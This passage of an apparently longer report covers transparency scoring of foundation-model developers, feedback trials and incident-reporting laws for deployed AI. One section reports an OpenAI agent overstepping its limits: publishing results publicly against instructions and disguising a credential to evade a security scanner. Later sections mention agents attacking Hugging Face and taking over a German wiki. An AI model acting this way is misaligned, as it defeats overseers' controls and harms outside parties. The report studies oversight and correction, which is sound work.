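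Kim and colleagues propose a method that covers both, using interviews with everyone from managers to affected members of the public, a rubric of good practice, and a report with recommendations. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents and a system that helps a public agency allocate housing aid, and also asked six experts for their opinions. They found problems specific to each system. It would take a longer study to learn whether organisations that receive such a report fix the problems.

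### Scoring companies on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies feedback on their practices rather than on a single product. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition.

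| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies, in reports for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

Companies' transparency scores rose after the first edition and then lost nearly all of the gain, but the researchers changed their methods both times, so the scores may not reflect openness alone. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same questions as the first edition but let companies write their own reports and publish new information in them. Companies did so on an average of 16.6 questions, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this. The information was new to the public, so the gain was real, but companies had never been asked for some of it before.

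The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and some became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The set of companies scored also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall from 58. The stricter questions, the absence of some companies that were on the 2024 list and a real decline in openness could all have contributed to the rest.

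There are signs of a real decline in transparency. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by two to six, although all five companies faced the same new questions. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that submitted a report when asked also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that runs the index. IBM, however, scored 95, the highest score so far.

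The clearest effect of feedback appears within the 2025 edition. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Changes in the questions or the companies can't explain the increase, because both stayed the same. Some of it came from the researchers learning about existing disclosures, and a little from more consistent scoring. Still, a company can respond more easily when it sees exactly which answers lost it points and can discuss them with someone than when it reads a ranking in the news. Brown and colleagues would expect this kind of feedback to help.

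Few companies responded to their draft scores by disclosing how they monitor their models after release. The average score was 43% on seven questions about monitoring, such as whether a company discloses security incidents and summarises users' feedback, and the four newcomers scored zero. On questions about how people use the models, the average was 25%. These figures measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still monitor its models carefully, and one with a high score may not follow its own policy.

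### Restricting an agent and restoring it

In 2026, OpenAI restricted one of its agents before the public had access to it. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it under supervision. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it sometimes got round restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one test, it published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

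OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. One reason is that the company's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step in such a sequence can look acceptable. The company suspended access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at this as a task went on.
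- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It restored limited access, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

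This response was more complete than most of those described so far. People detected the problem, someone with authority suspended the model, engineers changed both the model and its surroundings, and the company checked the result before restoring access. However, OpenAI tested the safeguards on tasks from the same incidents that prompted them, so they should do better there than on behaviour nobody has seen yet. The American infection charts also did better on old outbreaks than in real use.

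The replay was also imprecise, because a model does not always repeat its actions. OpenAI judged the severity of the missed actions itself and gave no figures for how many the monitor caught or how often it interrupted harmless work. The company says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Each reduction could also let more unwanted actions through, so it would make sense to repeat the replay after each one.

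A few weeks without a serious incident is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how much staff used the model. If they ran 300 long tasks and nothing serious happened, the true rate of serious incidents could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100 tasks. OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found that other OpenAI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

### How a trial could test the effect

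None of these changes had a randomised comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed. Randomised trials of both feedback to people who use AI and monitoring of the systems themselves are feasible.

To test feedback to users, researchers could recruit hospital wards that already use the same AI alert and randomly assign half to receive a quarterly report. Each report would show how often the ward's staff dismissed correct alerts or acted on false ones, compare the ward with others, and list the patients concerned. The other wards would receive reports after the trial. The main measure would be the share of alerts that staff handled correctly, as judged by clinicians who do not know which wards received reports during the trial. These clinicians should see only the information available at the time of the alert, because later treatment can make a false alarm look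 correct.

Suppose staff now handle 60% of alerts correctly and the reports raise this by 6.2 percentage points, the average effect of audit and feedback in the Cochrane review. Using the earlier formula for comparing two shares, researchers would need about 950 independent alerts per group. Allowing for clustering, with 100 alerts from each ward and a correlation of 0.05, they would need nearly six times as many, or about 57 wards per group. Reviewing the 11,400 alerts from both groups at five minutes each would take 950 hours. That is a lot of work but realistic, since some earlier trials of feedback recruited more general practices than this trial would need wards.

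The researchers should also count antibiotics given to patients without an infection, in case the reports simply persuade staff to act on every alert.

Testing the monitoring of a chatbot is harder, because a fix usually reaches all users at once and leaves no comparison group. A developer could randomise faults instead of users. Whenever complaints or automated checks pointed to a minor fault, the developer would randomly assign it either to a dedicated team immediately or to the usual queue. Serious faults would always go to the team. If the usual process fixes half of minor faults within 30 days, about 190 faults per group would be enough to detect an increase to 64%.

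Two problems could distort the result. Fixing one fault may also fix another still in the queue, which would hide some of the benefit. The dedicated team might also take engineers away from the queue, which would exaggerate the benefit. The developer could limit this by hiring extra staff for the team, and could check for it by comparing the queue's speed before and during the trial. It should also record whether each fix caused a new fault, since a team under pressure to work quickly might choose system prompt edits that cause trouble elsewhere.

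## What must be monitored, reported and corrected by law?

Laws on deployed AI mostly require companies to report serious incidents. Fewer require them to fix the fault, and few require outsiders to check that the fix worked. The EU's AI Act requires the most. Developers must monitor high-risk systems, report serious incidents and correct the cause, but these duties will have little practical effect before December 2027. In the United States and Britain, older rules on medical devices already cover some AI. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical incidents, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. It is too early to tell whether any of the AI laws reduces harm.

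### High-risk systems in the EU

High-risk systems include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and policing. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Developers must also write a monitoring plan.

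Article 72 does not specify which measures to use, so a developer could monitor diligently and still miss a serious fault. Epic's sepsis model looked much better under the company's own definition of sepsis than when hospital researchers checked it.

The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the plans. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Developers can now fit their plans to their own systems, but regulators will find it harder to compare results across developers.

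*Article 73*, from the same Commission text, covers serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields explains that these are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the harms listed in the Act. Those harms are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The developer must tell the national authority as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report.

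Deployers normally report to the developer. If the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, Freshfields notes, the deployer takes on the developer's duties.

After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must warn the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in any way that could obscure the cause, so engineers would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

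Article 73 does not require anyone to measure whether the correction worked. Continued monitoring should reveal a fault that comes back, but the developer does the monitoring. The Omnibus gives stronger powers to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office supervises most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to correct a breach by a deadline, and the company then has to describe what it did. That description doesn't prove that the fix worked, but the office can also send in outside auditors, who could test it. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

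Medical devices are largely exempt from Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires their developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Developers report injuries under the EU's medical device rules instead.

### When the EU duties start

Guides differ on the starting date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while the law firm Pinsent Masons lists monitoring and incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers agreed to postpone. The August 2026 date seems formally right, because the Omnibus postpones only three sections of the Act, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. But the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk and set the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Until those sections apply, it is hard to see which systems the two articles could cover.

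The postponed sections apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the monitoring duty for years, and would have a reason not to redesign the tool even if a new design would be safer.

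### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines, which the law firm network act legal lists in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

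OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. However, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that agents built on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If OpenAI had released none of the models involved, it might have had no duty to report.

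The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. A rule that starts at release would not cover such incidents, although they can harm outsiders as much as incidents after release.

Deadlines also don't make a company notice an incident. In the other case, OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents had taken over a German wiki. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it. The EU reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report long after the harm and still be on time.

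### AI medical devices in the US and UK

In the United States, a device manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the company has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

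The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to correct the causes of faults and to review whether the corrections worked. Few other rules on AI in use require this review so explicitly. Manufacturers review their own work, but FDA inspectors can examine the records.

Normally, a significant change to a device needs new FDA approval, which could discourage a company from retraining a model that has drifted. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis alert could get approval to retrain its model every year on recent patients and release each new version that catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed test. A plan makes correction easier, but it doesn't oblige the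 company to retrain a model that has got worse.

Stricter rules on monitoring medical devices came into force in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), 10 days if someone died or their health unexpectedly became much worse, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also investigate and correct faults, and report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This last duty is well suited to AI because drift may cause a growing number of minor errors before anyone is badly hurt. The MHRA agreed guiding principles for planned updates with the US and Canadian regulators in 2023, but these are not binding.

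### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to report the incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, but a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. An attack that damages only another company's computers may not qualify.

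SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. The law doesn't directly order developers to fix a fault, so a company's duty to act depends partly on what it has promised in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California's usual limit. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits, which could uncover problems that a company hasn't noticed or has chosen not to report. An experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests that how well these audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

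| Rule | Deadline for reports | Who receives them | Must the company correct the fault? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office | The report covers possible corrections, and the Commission can request measures | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
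| US, medical devices | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Yes, under separate quality rules | Fines, seizure of devices or prosecution |
| Great Britain, medical devices | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | MHRA | Yes | Prosecution |
| California, frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Only as its own framework provides | Up to $1 million per violation |
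| New York, frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not under the reporting rule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figure for high-risk systems comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests asked how companies monitor their models after release. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it does not have to rely only on companies' own reports.

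Asking a company how it monitors its models may prompt it to monitor them more, but the requests alone don't show that any company has done so. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the office prefers informal talks to formal powers when talks are enough. This makes its influence harder to see from outside. The office also has few staff; in July, The Next Web put the unit responsible for enforcement at 36 people.

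Evidence from medical devices suggests that compulsory reports don't always give warning of problems. US manufacturers have had to report serious incidents for decades, but Ren and colleagues found no public report or safety notice for about half of the recalled AI devices.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The European Commission argues in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that compulsory reports help to detect risks early, hold companies to account and allow quick action. They also remove a disadvantage for honest companies, because when reporting is voluntary, a developer that admits its faults can look worse than a rival that hides them. Arnold and Llerena see the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the law should require companies to share more. OpenAI did not say publicly that its agents were responsible until five days after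 Hugging Face announced the breach, and other possible targets might have needed that information sooner.

Companies object that they can't always tell what to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad criticism from industry that terms in the EU definition are vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) casts doubt on whether everyone can judge the threshold for a serious incident in the same way. The Commission was due to publish guidance to help with this in August 2025, but did not release even a draft until late September.

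Vague rules encourage over-reporting, because a company risks a fine for leaving out an incident but usually not for reporting a trivial one. Suppose an authority gets 500 reports a year, 50 of them about real hazards. Companies then become more cautious and send 5,000, 60 of them about real hazards, so the share about real hazards drops from 10% to 1.2%. If each report takes two hours to read, the authority now needs about six full-time staff instead of one. With only one, it will probably miss more hazards than before.

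Companies also have to pay for monitoring and legal advice, and may have to report one event to several regulators. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) raises the problem of overlapping duties and reporting fatigue. The Act reduces this overlap by requiring companies to report only fundamental-rights breaches where equivalent rules already cover other incidents. This saves work, but reports of similar AI faults in hospitals, banks and power grids may then go to different authorities, making a pattern harder to notice.

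Confidentiality is a harder objection, because the most useful reports can also be the most sensitive. A report might include patients' records, trade secrets or an explanation of how an attacker got past a safeguard. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and, from 2027, will publish an annual summary without names. That protects companies and patients, but a hospital reading the summary won't learn whether it uses the faulty product.
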